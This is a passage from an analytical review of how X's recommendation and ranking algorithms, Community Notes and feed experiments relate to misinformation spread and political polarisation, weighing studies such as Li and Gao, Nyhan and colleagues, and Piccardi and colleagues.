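Collaborative filtering matters most in finding posts by accounts the user does not follow. X's guide to the 2023 code lists a service that keeps a graph of interactions between users and posts and follows its links to find candidate posts. Searching the network of follows and engagements supplied about 15% of the feed.

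A larger share came from methods that place users and posts in a learned space. One of these, SimClusters, finds communities around influential users with a custom form of matrix factorisation. In 2023 it had 145,000 communities, ranging from a few thousand members to hundreds of millions. The more a community's members like a post, the more closely the system associates the post with that community.

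A false post could therefore pass between similar users at this stage. If some members of a community like a hoax, it is more likely to become a candidate for the other members, much as user-based nearest neighbours recommended x to u1 in the running example. But a community of hundreds of millions is too large to be much of an echo chamber, and most candidates never reach the top of the feed.

The ranker treats all candidates alike, whichever method found them. It predicts how likely the user is to react to a post in each of several ways, and the system adds up the predictions:

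S = Σ w(k) · p(k), summed over the kinds of reaction k

Here p(k) is the predicted probability of a reaction and w(k) is its weight. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. A 10% chance of a reply therefore counted for more than a 100% chance of a retweet.

### What X changed in 2026

X released new source code for its algorithm on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the May version of its guide to that code, X (2026) says it has removed all hand-designed features and most hand-written rules.

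The new system uses two neural networks to find posts from accounts the user does not follow. One turns the user's features and past engagement into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. The system retrieves the posts whose lists have the highest dot product with the user's, the same calculation used in matrix factorisation.

The new ranker is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It uses the user's engagement history to predict 15 actions, including blocking the author and reporting the post. X still scores posts by a weighted sum of these predictions, with negative weights for hostile actions. Past behaviour is therefore the main input to both stages, which makes it harder to separate collaborative filtering from ranking.

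In August 2026, X published the weights themselves. According to Li and Gao, the weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5, and quotes (reposts with a comment) also received a weight of 5. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the 13 August release also included code for filtering posts.

*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the public code by a user named Mick, lists four increases since August in the penalty weight for a predicted "not interested" response, from 43.2 to 55.72.

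### One-click reactions and low-credibility posts

Li and Gao used the 2023 code to investigate why posts from unreliable sources might benefit from X's ranking. They argue that the weighted sum lets many likes and retweets make up for a lack of replies, which they call "engagement fungibility". They class likes and retweets as fast reactions because each takes one click, and replies and quotes as slow ones because they require writing.

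Their proposed remedy reduces a post's score when it is unlikely to attract slow reactions:

new score = S · σ((S_slow − θ) / 0.5)

S_slow is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and the logistic function σ turns the result into a multiplier between 0 and 1. The two invented posts below have no predicted quotes, and θ is 1.

| | Reply | Retweet | Like | Original score | New score |
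|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2% | 30% | 60% | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Post B | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Post A ranks first under the original rule, although people are less than half as likely to reply to it, and the threshold reverses the order.

Li and Gao tested the idea on 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, written by 4.3 million accounts between May and November. They labelled each post by the credibility of the sites it linked to, rating 0.8% of posts low-credibility and 1.4% high-credibility. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility posts and 46% on high-credibility posts. This part of the evidence comes directly from the records, without simulation.

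They then rebuilt the ranker on a smaller scale, with four predicted reactions and 18 features instead of several thousand. Since X had published no weight for quotes in 2023, they set it to 2. A simulation converted each post's score into exposure and then into reactions. Simulated exposure matched actual impressions fairly well. Among 18,884 labelled posts, the low-credibility ones received 22.1% of simulated exposure and 20.6% of actual impressions.

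The main test used 2,500 posts of each kind. The table shows how each scoring rule changed the difference in average exposure (low-credibility posts minus high-credibility posts). A post with a median score receives about 100 exposures.

| Scoring rule | Change in the difference |
|---|---|
| Threshold on slow reactions | −37.8 |
| Fast reactions only multiply the slow score | −16.1 |
| Penalty for a high ratio of fast to slow reactions | −2.6 |
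| Original sum with the reply weight halved | +1.5 |

Low-credibility posts already received less exposure than high-credibility ones, so the rules that produced negative changes widened this gap, although Li and Gao describe the changes as narrowing a gap. The advantage they identify for low-credibility posts is relative, because these posts get more exposure under the original rule than they would under a rule that required replies.

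The effect is also smaller than it looks in the table. With total exposure held constant, the share going to low-credibility posts fell by 5.0% with θ at 1 and 8.1% with θ at 2. These are relative changes, and the published figures imply that the share fell from about 44% to 42% and 41%. Li and Gao found no loss of expected engagement, partly because the top 10% of posts were the same under both rules. For the same reason, someone who reads only the top of the feed might see little difference.

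Two of the study's own checks raise doubts about the explanation. Setting the weights of likes and retweets to zero, which prevents them from replacing replies, produced only 6.9% of the threshold's effect. A threshold on likes and retweets instead of replies and quotes had an effect 12.1 exposures smaller than the real threshold's 37.8, so about two thirds of the effect remained.

Much of the effect may therefore come from using any threshold, since a threshold magnifies differences in score and high-credibility posts already tended to score higher. Li and Gao point out in reply that their threshold demoted posts that relied on fast reactions, while the alternative promoted them. This shows that the kind of reaction matters, though perhaps less than they imply.

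Changing the weights did not reliably help. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74% shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts. The 2026 weights for replies and quotes made no statistically detectable difference. But the rebuilt ranker does not predict link copying, a quick action that X now weights heavily, so the test covers only part of the new formula.

The threshold does not detect false claims either. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the threshold demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. They repeated the check on 851 posts with fact-checking notes from X's users, who had rated 805 of them as misleading. The posts with notes relied less on fast reactions than similar posts without notes did. A rule that reduces exposure to unreliable publishers may therefore do nothing about false claims from anyone else.

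The study also does not test whether misinformation spreads among like-minded users. The 18 features describe the post, its author and the time, but not the reader, so each post gets the same score for every user. The results were identical with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 simulated users because a post's spread depended only on its own score and predicted reactions. Li and Gao attribute the advantage of low-credibility posts to the scoring rule, and that advantage would exist even if no two users had anything in common.

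### Audits of real recommendations

Researchers audit a working recommender by observing what it suggests, often through automated accounts. In their 2022 audit of Twitter's friend recommender, Duskin and colleagues had each automated account start by following a single Senate candidate. The accounts then added contacts twice a day for three to eight weeks, either from Twitter's suggestions or from retweets. For comparison, the team examined 928 real followers of the same candidates.

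| Average per account | Followed Twitter's suggestions | Followed retweeted accounts | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican start: contacts who lean right | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |
| Democratic start: contacts who lean left | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Republican start: posts about misleading election stories | 0.21% | 0.74% | 0.62% |
| Democratic start: posts about misleading election stories | 0.076% | 0.065% | 0.11% |

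Twitter's suggestions led to a lower share of posts about misleading stories than following retweets did only for accounts that started with a Republican, for which the share was less than a third as large. For accounts that started with a Democrat, the share was slightly higher with Twitter's suggestions.

Network density alone would have suggested the opposite. Among the contacts of accounts that started with a Republican, 19% of possible follow links existed when the accounts followed suggestions and 13% when they followed retweets. For accounts that started with a Democrat, the figures were 18% and 7%.

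The audit tested only part of what collaborative filtering can do. The audit accounts never liked, shared or replied to anything, so Twitter had no record of their reactions to match with other people's. The team also counted every post by the accounts that the audit accounts followed, whether or not the feed would have displayed it. The audit used 20 accounts, one of which Twitter suspended, so a few early suggestions could have shaped the averages.

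Other audits have examined Twitter's ranked feed. Duskin and colleagues describe one which found that the ranked feed showed a wider range of sources than the chronological feed, but may also have increased the difference between partisan groups. Li and Gao cite studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that the ranked feed amplified low-credibility and political content, and a 2025 study in which it amplified divisive posts that users said they did not want.

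Several audits of YouTube reviewed by Duskin and colleagues found that watching videos that promote misinformation leads to recommendations of similar videos. Another study found that YouTube's recommender led people into only mild political echo chambers and favoured moderately conservative videos. Other research suggests that recommendations are not the main reason people watch extreme videos on the platform.

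These findings are compatible because they measure different things. An automated account that watches ten conspiracy videos in a row shows what YouTube recommends to someone who behaves that way, but not how many people do so or why they started. If one viewer in a thousand watched this way, the recommender could strongly affect that person but have almost no effect on total viewing.

Such an audit also cannot show that the platform recommended a video because similar users watched it. Two videos about the same vaccine hoax probably share an audience, but they also share words in their titles and transcripts, so a content-based recommender might suggest the same next video as a collaborative one.

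### Why outside audits rarely isolate one component

An auditor who sees only an account's feed cannot tell whether candidate selection or ranking raised its share of false posts. Suppose that 2% of all posts on a platform are false, but 6% of those in the feed are. Candidate selection may have tripled the share and the ranker left it unchanged, or the candidates may have contained 2% false posts and the ranker ranked the false ones higher. Collaborative filtering in candidate selection could be responsible only in the first case.

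Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological feed of followed accounts doesn't show whether ranking or candidate selection causes a difference, because the chronological feed removes both the ranker and the posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The same uncertainty applies to the study that Bonk (2026) covers in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, since candidate selection, ranking or both could fill a feed with provocative posts.

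Users' own choices add to the difficulty, because the accounts they follow determine half of the candidates and their clicks train the models. Duskin and colleagues found that the political mix of real followers usually fell between those of their two groups of automated accounts, which suggests that neither recommendations nor retweets alone explain the networks people build.

Published code is of limited help. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* points out that the 2023 release lacked important parameters, features, model weights and data. The same analysis gives a reply the weight of 27 retweets, twice the figure that Li and Gao use; the difference probably arose because X revised the file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that X had already updated the file once and that platforms often adjust such weights.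 An audit that takes two months may therefore cover more than one version of the system.

The May 2026 release included a small trained model and a program that runs both retrieval and ranking. Researchers can use these to change one stage while keeping the other fixed, which they could not do from outside. But the small model has only two layers and may behave differently from the full version.

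Another approach is to infer the recommender from users' behaviour. *Why am I seeing this?* (Guidotti, Patania and colleagues, 2025) trained models of user behaviour under different assumptions about which recommender was in use, and checked which assumption made the observed behaviour most likely. The candidates included LightGCN, a collaborative filtering method that learns from the interaction graph. The correct assumption fitted best in most cases, but the test used simulated choices in a network of academic co-authors, where the recommender was known. On a real platform, the true recommender might not be among the candidates.

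The most direct test would be for the platform to switch off community-based candidate selection for a random group of users, leave the ranker unchanged, and check whether false posts then crossed between communities more often.

### Community Notes

X also uses matrix factorisation in Community Notes, but for a purpose almost opposite to recommending what similar people like. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful.

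The basic method predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating(u, n) = μ + b(u) + b(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here μ is the overall average, b(u) reflects how generous the rater is, and f(u) and f(n) are learned numbers representing the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The product of f(u) and f(n) accounts for raters' preference for notes that suit their side. The term b(n) measures the note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint, and a note appears only if its b(n) is high enough.

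Suppose eight raters have a viewpoint of −1 and two have a viewpoint of +1. This example leaves out μ, b(u) and the training penalties on large values to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Eight raters on one side | Two raters on the other | Share who find it helpful | b(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 helpful | 0 helpful | 80% | 0.50 |
| Note B | 6 helpful | 2 helpful | 80% | 0.88 |

Notes A and B have the same share of helpful ratings, but B scores much higher because both sides support it. A standard recommender would use the viewpoint term to show note A to the side that likes it, whereas Community Notes uses the term to discount that side's support. How matrix factorisation affects division therefore depends on which part of the result a platform uses.

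*Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* (2023) compares how people are affected when their posts receive Community Notes and when individual users reply with a link to a fact-check. The research team's summary, *Individual Misinformation Tagging Reinforces Echo Chambers; Collective Tagging Does Not*, reports an analysis of over 700,000 tweets by people who had received one or the other. The team measured political diversity by whether a post cited a source from the opposing side, and content diversity by how far its subject departed from the person's earlier posts.

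After an individual fact-checked someone, that person's posts immediately became less diverse on both measures. After a Community Note, neither measure fell significantly, and content diversity rose briefly. Individual replies were shorter, more toxic and more emotional than Community Notes, but these features explained only part of the difference.

People in both groups had been exploring unfamiliar sources and topics before the fact-check arrived. This complicates the result because people who are exploring more than usual are likely to return to old habits anyway. The team compared people with their own earlier trends and with similar people who received a fact-check later, but neither comparison entirely rules out this explanation. Community Notes also take longer to appear, so some of the return could have happened before the note appeared. However, the difference between the two kinds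 of fact-check persisted when the team controlled for the delay.

The measures also describe the range of one person's posts, which is closer to a filter bubble than to a group echo chamber. They would count a person who cites an opposing newspaper only to attack it as politically diverse. The study therefore supports the view that a note backed by both sides does not make the person who receives it retreat to familiar sources, but it doesn't measure whether Community Notes reduce the separation between groups of users.

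## Whether the metrics track polarisation in people's attitudes

The metrics for lists, groups and false items do not measure what people think or feel, so using them as evidence of polarisation requires assumptions about how people respond to the content they receive. The most important assumption is that changing people's feeds changes their attitudes. Several teams have tested this by altering people's feeds and then asking about their views.

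### From items shown to opinions held

Issue polarisation is the distance between people's opinions, and affective polarisation is hostility between opposing groups. Surveys often measure hostility with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Either kind of polarisation can change without the other, because people who agree about the minimum wage may still dislike each other's party.

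In their survey of ideological isolation, Wang and colleagues distinguish four types: living in a segregated part of a network, receiving one-sided content, interacting mainly with similar people, and becoming less open to other views. Network data and click records can show the first three. The fourth requires evidence of what people think, and inferring it from networks and clicks requires a separate assumption at each step.

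| Researchers observe that | They infer that | This assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| A system recommended an item | The user took in its message | The user noticed and read it |
| A user clicked on or shared an item | The user agrees with it | People do not click out of curiosity or share things to mock them |
| Two users chose the same items | They hold similar views | The items divide people by opinion, not by language, job or hobby |
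| A user received mostly one side | The user's views became more extreme | People move towards what they read |
| Opinions moved apart | Hostility grew | Disagreement leads to dislike |
| Individuals changed their views | The population became more divided | The two camps moved in different directions |

The last assumption is easy to overlook. If two camps hold average opinions of 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and recommendations raise each person's opinion by 0.05, every opinion has changed but the camps are still 0.4 apart.

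A metric might also track polarisation without showing what caused it. People with strong views tend to choose one-sided sources, so a narrow feed may result from their views. A correlation is enough to detect polarisation, but blaming the recommender requires evidence that changing the feed changes attitudes. *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (2025), an article on two experiments in Germany and the US, notes that some studies link platform use to polarisation, but that it is still an open question whether ideological filtering of news explains the link.

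### Slanted recommendations on a site like YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States, run on a video site built to resemble YouTube. Three tested filter bubbles, one with videos about gun control and two with videos about the minimum wage. Participants answered a survey, returned about a week later and watched an opening video. They then chose each further video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total, and answered a second survey. They spent an average of 23 minutes on the site.

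The team took real YouTube recommendations and randomly varied their political mix. The balanced version offered two videos from each side, while the slanted version offered three that agreed with the previous video and one that disagreed. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side.

Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in which videos were available can account for these shifts.

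Attitudes changed much less. The team averaged each person's answers into a policy index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and compared the two versions for four groups of people in each experiment. Only two of these 12 comparisons showed a statistically detectable effect, both in the third experiment. With slanted recommendations, conservatives ended up 0.03 further to the right, and moderates who had begun with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to a fifth of the group moving one step to the right on every five-point question.

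The paper's claim that more partisan recommendations have "no detectable polarizing effects" in the short term is therefore slightly too strong. But the second experiment, on the same issue, did not show these effects, and the team found no consistent effect on hostility between parties. The experiments were also large enough to detect changes as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on the index. In the slanted version, moderates who began with a conservative video finished with slightly more conservative views than those who began with a liberal one, so the survey could detect persuasion.

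The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a platform recommends increasingly extreme content. Its 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect, but the side the videos took affected moderates, as before.

The slanted recommendations were milder than the phrase "filter bubble" suggests. A list with two videos from each side has a viewpoint entropy of 1 bit, a list split three to one has 0.81, and a completely one-sided list has 0. The recommendations also did not depend on participants' earlier YouTube viewing. The experiments therefore tested a moderately one-sided supply of videos, not collaborative filtering that adapts to each user.

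### Less like-minded content on Facebook

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed real feeds for much longer. For three months around the 2020 US election, they ranked content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. The results cover 23,377 people. Meta, which owns Facebook, took part in the research but could not block publication.

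| Average share of content seen | Unchanged feed | Less like-minded content |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From sources that repeatedly post misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The change made the feeds less like echo chambers by any measure based on exposure, and participants saw over a quarter less content from repeat sources of misinformation. Yet it had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, which included hostility between parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all of them. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically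 vary.)

People also partly offset the change. They engaged less with like-minded content in total because they saw less of it, but they were more likely to react to each like-minded post they saw. Total engagement with content from the other side rose, but people were less likely to react to each post.

The treatment may have removed little political content. The average participant with an unchanged feed saw 143 items a day from like-minded sources, compared with 92 in the treated group. But political content made up only 6.9% of what the median US user saw. If the same share applied to the 51-item difference, the treatment removed only three or four political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all like-minded content, political or not, because a friend's non-political posts can still reinforce a political identity. Their experiment is therefore a good test of reducing contact with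 one's own side on Facebook, but a weaker test of reducing exposure to partisan argument.

The team also measured how common one-sided feeds were among all active adult users in the US. The median user received 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from the other side. Only 20.6% of users received more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

### News from the other side

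Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found that adding news from the other side affected hostility. Levy recruited American Facebook users through advertisements and randomly assigned them to be invited to follow up to four liberal news outlets, to be invited to follow up to four conservative ones, or to be in a control group. A survey about two months later measured their attitudes.

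Exposure to news from the other side made people less negative about the opposing party, by about one degree on the feeling thermometer. But Levy found no evidence that the outlets' political leanings changed people's opinions, so a study that measured only opinions would have missed the effect. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Levy suggests that participants came to understand better why the other party held its positions, which would explain how they could become less hostile without changing their minds.

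Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets on the other political side, even when people had subscribed to those outlets. Levy concludes from these two findings that social media algorithms may increase polarisation by limiting exposure to opposing news. Levy also estimates that a feed with equal shares of news from both sides would narrow the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other by 3.94 degrees. However, the experiment varied subscriptions, not the algorithm. The estimate assumes that a much larger change in exposure would work in the same way, and that people would react to news the algorithm chose as they did to news they had agreed to follow.

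The results of the Facebook experiments do not necessarily conflict. Levy added news outlets from the other side, whereas Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content of every kind, and more than half of what replaced it came from sources on neither side. Exposure to the other side's arguments may reduce hostility even if less contact with one's own side does not. An overall diversity score could rise by the same amount in both cases.

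### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) selected posts by what they expressed rather than which political side they came from. *Science* published the paper in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The team recruited 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

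A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what people saw before the treatment. After three days with unchanged feeds, the team spent a week moving hostile posts down for some people in one experiment and adding extra ones for some people in the other. Each experiment had its own control group. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

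| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, final survey | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 degrees (−4.53 to −0.59) |

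The intervals in the final survey almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But the effects went in opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected, and participants' answers within the feed agree with the final survey. Most participants said they had noticed no change, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects with about three years of the historical rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison shows how large the effects were but not how long they last, because the final survey took place the day after the treatment ended. The treatment also changed how angry and sad people felt while using the feed, but these effects were no longer detectable in the final survey.

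The usual metrics could miss such a change. Suppose a feed contains ten posts about an election, all from one side, and three of them are abusive. Replacing those three with polite posts from the same side would leave the scores for topic, viewpoint and source unchanged, although the experiment suggests that readers might feel warmer towards the other party. In a comment for the Science Media Centre Spain, a researcher argues that this helps to reconcile the earlier results, since changing the ideological mix often does little while targeting hostility has a measurable effect. The researcher also cautions that the experiment took place during a heated campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

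The experiment does not establish that X's own ranking makes people more hostile. The team suggests that ranking by engagement probably already amplifies hostile posts, because political posts attract more engagement than other posts. But hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. Ranking by engagement might therefore show people more political posts, including hostile ones, without favouring the hostile ones over other political posts.

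A larger experiment during the same election lasted six months. Researchers used a browser extension to re-rank posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for desktop users, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative algorithms. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. Algorithms can therefore affect hostility over months as well as days, although the average effect was small and some of the five may have had larger effects than others.

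### What a null result leaves open

An experiment that finds no effect limits how large the effect could be for the people, treatment and period it studied. Liu and colleagues defend their short treatment by pointing out that persuasion experiments published in the same journal over the previous decade had a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many found strong effects. This is a good answer to the objection that 23 minutes is too short to change someone's mind, but, as the team acknowledges, it does not rule out an effect that takes years of daily use to develop.

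The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* makes a related criticism of Meta's 2020 experiments. Changing the ranking for about a month and a half affected hostility by less than 0.03 standard deviations, while hostility across the US had grown by 1.1 standard deviations. The analysis concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to that growth. An effect of 0.03 that recurred every month and a half and never faded would add up to 1.1 in less than five years. That assumption is extreme because the effects of persuasion often fade. The analysis also finds other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much.

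The people in these experiments also had years of political experience, and if Facebook had made someone more partisan over a decade, three months with a different feed might not undo it. Nyhan and colleagues point out that reducing like-minded content may have a smaller effect than increasing it would, but they chose not to test an increase for ethical reasons. They found no sign that the effect varied with age or with how long people had used Facebook. But an election campaign is a difficult time to change anyone's mind, and a new user with unsettled views might respond differently.

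An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If recommendations made 1% of users more extreme by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for any of these experiments to detect. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the US at the time, so 1% would be 2.3 million people. Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 effects in subgroups, defined by characteristics such as ideology and digital literacy, and none was statistically significant. This makes a large effect on any of those subgroups unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about vulnerable people whom those characteristics don't identify.

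Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on the whole population. Suppose engagement-based feeds reward angry politicians, so politicians become angrier everywhere, including on television, and this makes everyone 5 degrees colder towards the other party. People's own feeds make them a further 1 degree colder. An experiment that gives half its participants a calmer feed can detect only the 1 degree, because both halves are exposed to the same politicians. Liu and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Their experiments kept the supply of videos largely fixed, whereas in practice creators respond to what a platform rewards.

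These objections explain how harm could exist despite the null results, but they are not evidence of harm. The positive results from Levy and from Piccardi and colleagues support the worry better because they show that some changes to a feed affect hostility, although neither experiment tested a recommender that groups people by similarity.

### How conclusions vary with definitions and methods

Another reason studies disagree about echo chambers is that researchers look for them in different ways. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann and colleagues compared 129 quantitative studies of social media published up to the end of 2023. They found that 69 supported the hypothesis that echo chambers split the public into increasingly polarised groups, 34 had mixed results and 25 went against it.

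Studies that measured homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, or used computational methods often supported the echo chamber hypothesis. Studies of what people encountered across all their media, often based on surveys, tended to challenge it. An earlier review of 55 studies similarly found clear evidence of echo chambers in records of online behaviour but not in people's own reports.

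Retweet networks and surveys can give different results for the same person, and both can be accurate. Someone who retweets only left-wing accounts, but also watches the evening news and reads a conservative newspaper, would appear deep inside a cluster in a retweet network and report a varied media diet in a survey. But survey respondents may misremember what they read or exaggerate its variety.

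Many studies based on behaviour are also partly circular, because they infer people's political leaning from the accounts they follow or the sites they link to. If a researcher labels people conservative because they share conservative sites, and then reports that conservatives mostly share conservative sites, the finding partly follows from the label. Asking people directly about their politics would give an independent check.

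The count of 69 to 25 is not a reliable measure of how often echo chambers occur. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, and it notes that studies with negative findings may be harder to publish. It also treats "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" as one concept, so the totals combine evidence about networks with evidence about what systems recommend. The search required one of those two terms and a term for social media. It did not include "recommendation algorithms" because adding that and similar terms produced more than 10,000 results. The review therefore covers social networks better than it covers research on recommenders. Many of its studies also concern the United States, where a two-party system makes it easy to sort people into two camps.

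### What validating a metric would require

To find out whether a rising score means that users are becoming more polarised, researchers would need four things:

- **Viewpoint labels.** They must know which side an item or user takes, from evidence other than the clicks or links that the metric uses.
- **Surveys of the same users.** They must ask the people whose records they score about their opinions and their feelings towards the other side.
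- **Repeated measurement.** They must measure both the score and the attitudes before and after a change, to see whether the two move together.
- **A comparison group.** They must give similar people a different recommender, preferably at random, to separate its effect from that of an election or other news.

Few studies of the metrics come close. In the table, the last three rows are attitude experiments.

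| Study | Labels | Survey of attitudes | Repeated measurement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | Fake news | No, likes and ratings | Not of attitudes | Other algorithms |
| Alatawi and colleagues | Leaning inferred from links, for some users | No | No | Non-political events |
| Noordeh and colleagues | Film tags | No | Ten simulated rounds | None |
| Ge and colleagues | None for viewpoint | No | Start and end of the period | Users who ignored recommendations |
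| Fernández and colleagues | False claims | No | Two rounds, the second simulated | Random and most popular |
| Liu and colleagues | Side taken by each video | Yes | Before and after | Random assignment |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Leaning of each source | Yes | Five surveys | Random assignment |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostility of each post | Yes | Before, during and after | Random assignment |

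Some simulations do track opinions, but their designers choose the rule by which opinions change, so they cannot test whether the rule is right.

An experiment that has all four can also show how much attitudes change when a metric changes. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded share by 17.5 percentage points and ruled out effects above 0.12 standard deviations. If attitudes respond in proportion, a 10-point change in the like-minded share moves them by less than 0.07 standard deviations over three months. A recommender that raised the share by 5 points would then be expected to move attitudes by less than 0.04 standard deviations, over a similar period and for similar people. Nobody can yet make this conversion for intra-list similarity or random walk controversy.

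Surveying people more than once is expensive, but it reduces the number of participants needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations between two equally sized groups, researchers need about 35,000 people if they survey them only at the end. If they also survey everyone beforehand, and the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, they need about 12,500.

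Keeping those people in the study is also difficult. In slides on the Facebook experiment, Levy (2024) reports samples of 37,494 people for news subscriptions, 17,635 for the final survey and 1,835 for the browser extension that recorded which news people saw. Validating a metric requires both exposure and attitudes for the same person, so these data could be used to validate one on at most 1,835 people.

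Measures of separation between groups need a different experimental design, because they give one score to a whole network. A site with a million users has a million list scores but only one random walk controversy score, and assigning half its users to a new recommender would leave both halves in the same network. Researchers would have to assign whole communities instead, such as the readers of separate local news sites. They could give some sites user-based nearest neighbours and others most-popular recommendation, then check whether readers became more hostile where the separation score rose most. The experiment would need many sites, since each counts as a single observation. It would also capture some effects that experiments on individuals miss, because people who influence each other would mostly use the same recommender.
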